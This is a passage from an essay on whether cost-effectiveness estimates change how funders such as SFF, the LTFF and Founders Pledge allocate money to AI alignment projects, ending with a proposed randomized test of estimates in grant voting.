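As a rejected applicant, he had an interest in the matter, and a short rejection email doesn't show what the funder's staff had calculated. The comparison with housing also has limits. Officials can count apartments, and everyone agrees that more of them is better. A rubric for alignment research would need to set how many points a new interpretability method deserves compared with a new safety test, and evaluators disagree about that kind of relative value. Still, a rubric would make staff apply the same weights to every application and would let outsiders debate those weights.

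### Has an estimate ever changed a decision?

There is almost no public evidence that an estimate of an alignment project's value has changed a funder's decision. Numbers determine which projects get money at SFF and in the LTFF's votes, but the people who choose those numbers may be expressing what they would have decided anyway. Founders Pledge uses its ratings to decide what to recommend, but has not published a case in which a rating overturned its staff's first impression.

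Outside AI, Coefficient Giving once published what it called "extremely rough internal calculations" for its grants in scientific research and American policy. Many of the grants seemed likely to do more good than giving cash to poor people, but relatively few matched high-end estimates for GiveWell's best charities, which were about ten times as good as cash. Coefficient Giving still argued for continuing the grants. That may have been right, since the calculations were very uncertain, but it shows that a funder can take an estimate seriously without acting on it.

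The Cross-Cause Fund is the clearest case of a funder using a model to allocate money, but it doesn't use the model to evaluate individual alignment projects. Rethink Priorities calls its models "inevitably imperfect" and treats this as a reason to spread money across causes.

Organisations that publish evaluations may do so because they are short of money. Kidd believes AI Safety Camp commissioned an independent analysis of its work because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. If so, comparing the budgets of programmes with and without published estimates would make the estimates look useless or even harmful, whatever their real effect on donors.

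A fund could test whether estimates change its own decisions with little extra work. Managers would vote on every application, see cost-effectiveness estimates for a random half, and then vote on all of them again. If the estimates rarely moved a project across the funding threshold, the fund could reserve them for its largest grants. If they often did, the fund would still need to find out whether the new decisions were better, perhaps by checking years later whether other people had used the work from the projects it funded and those it turned down.
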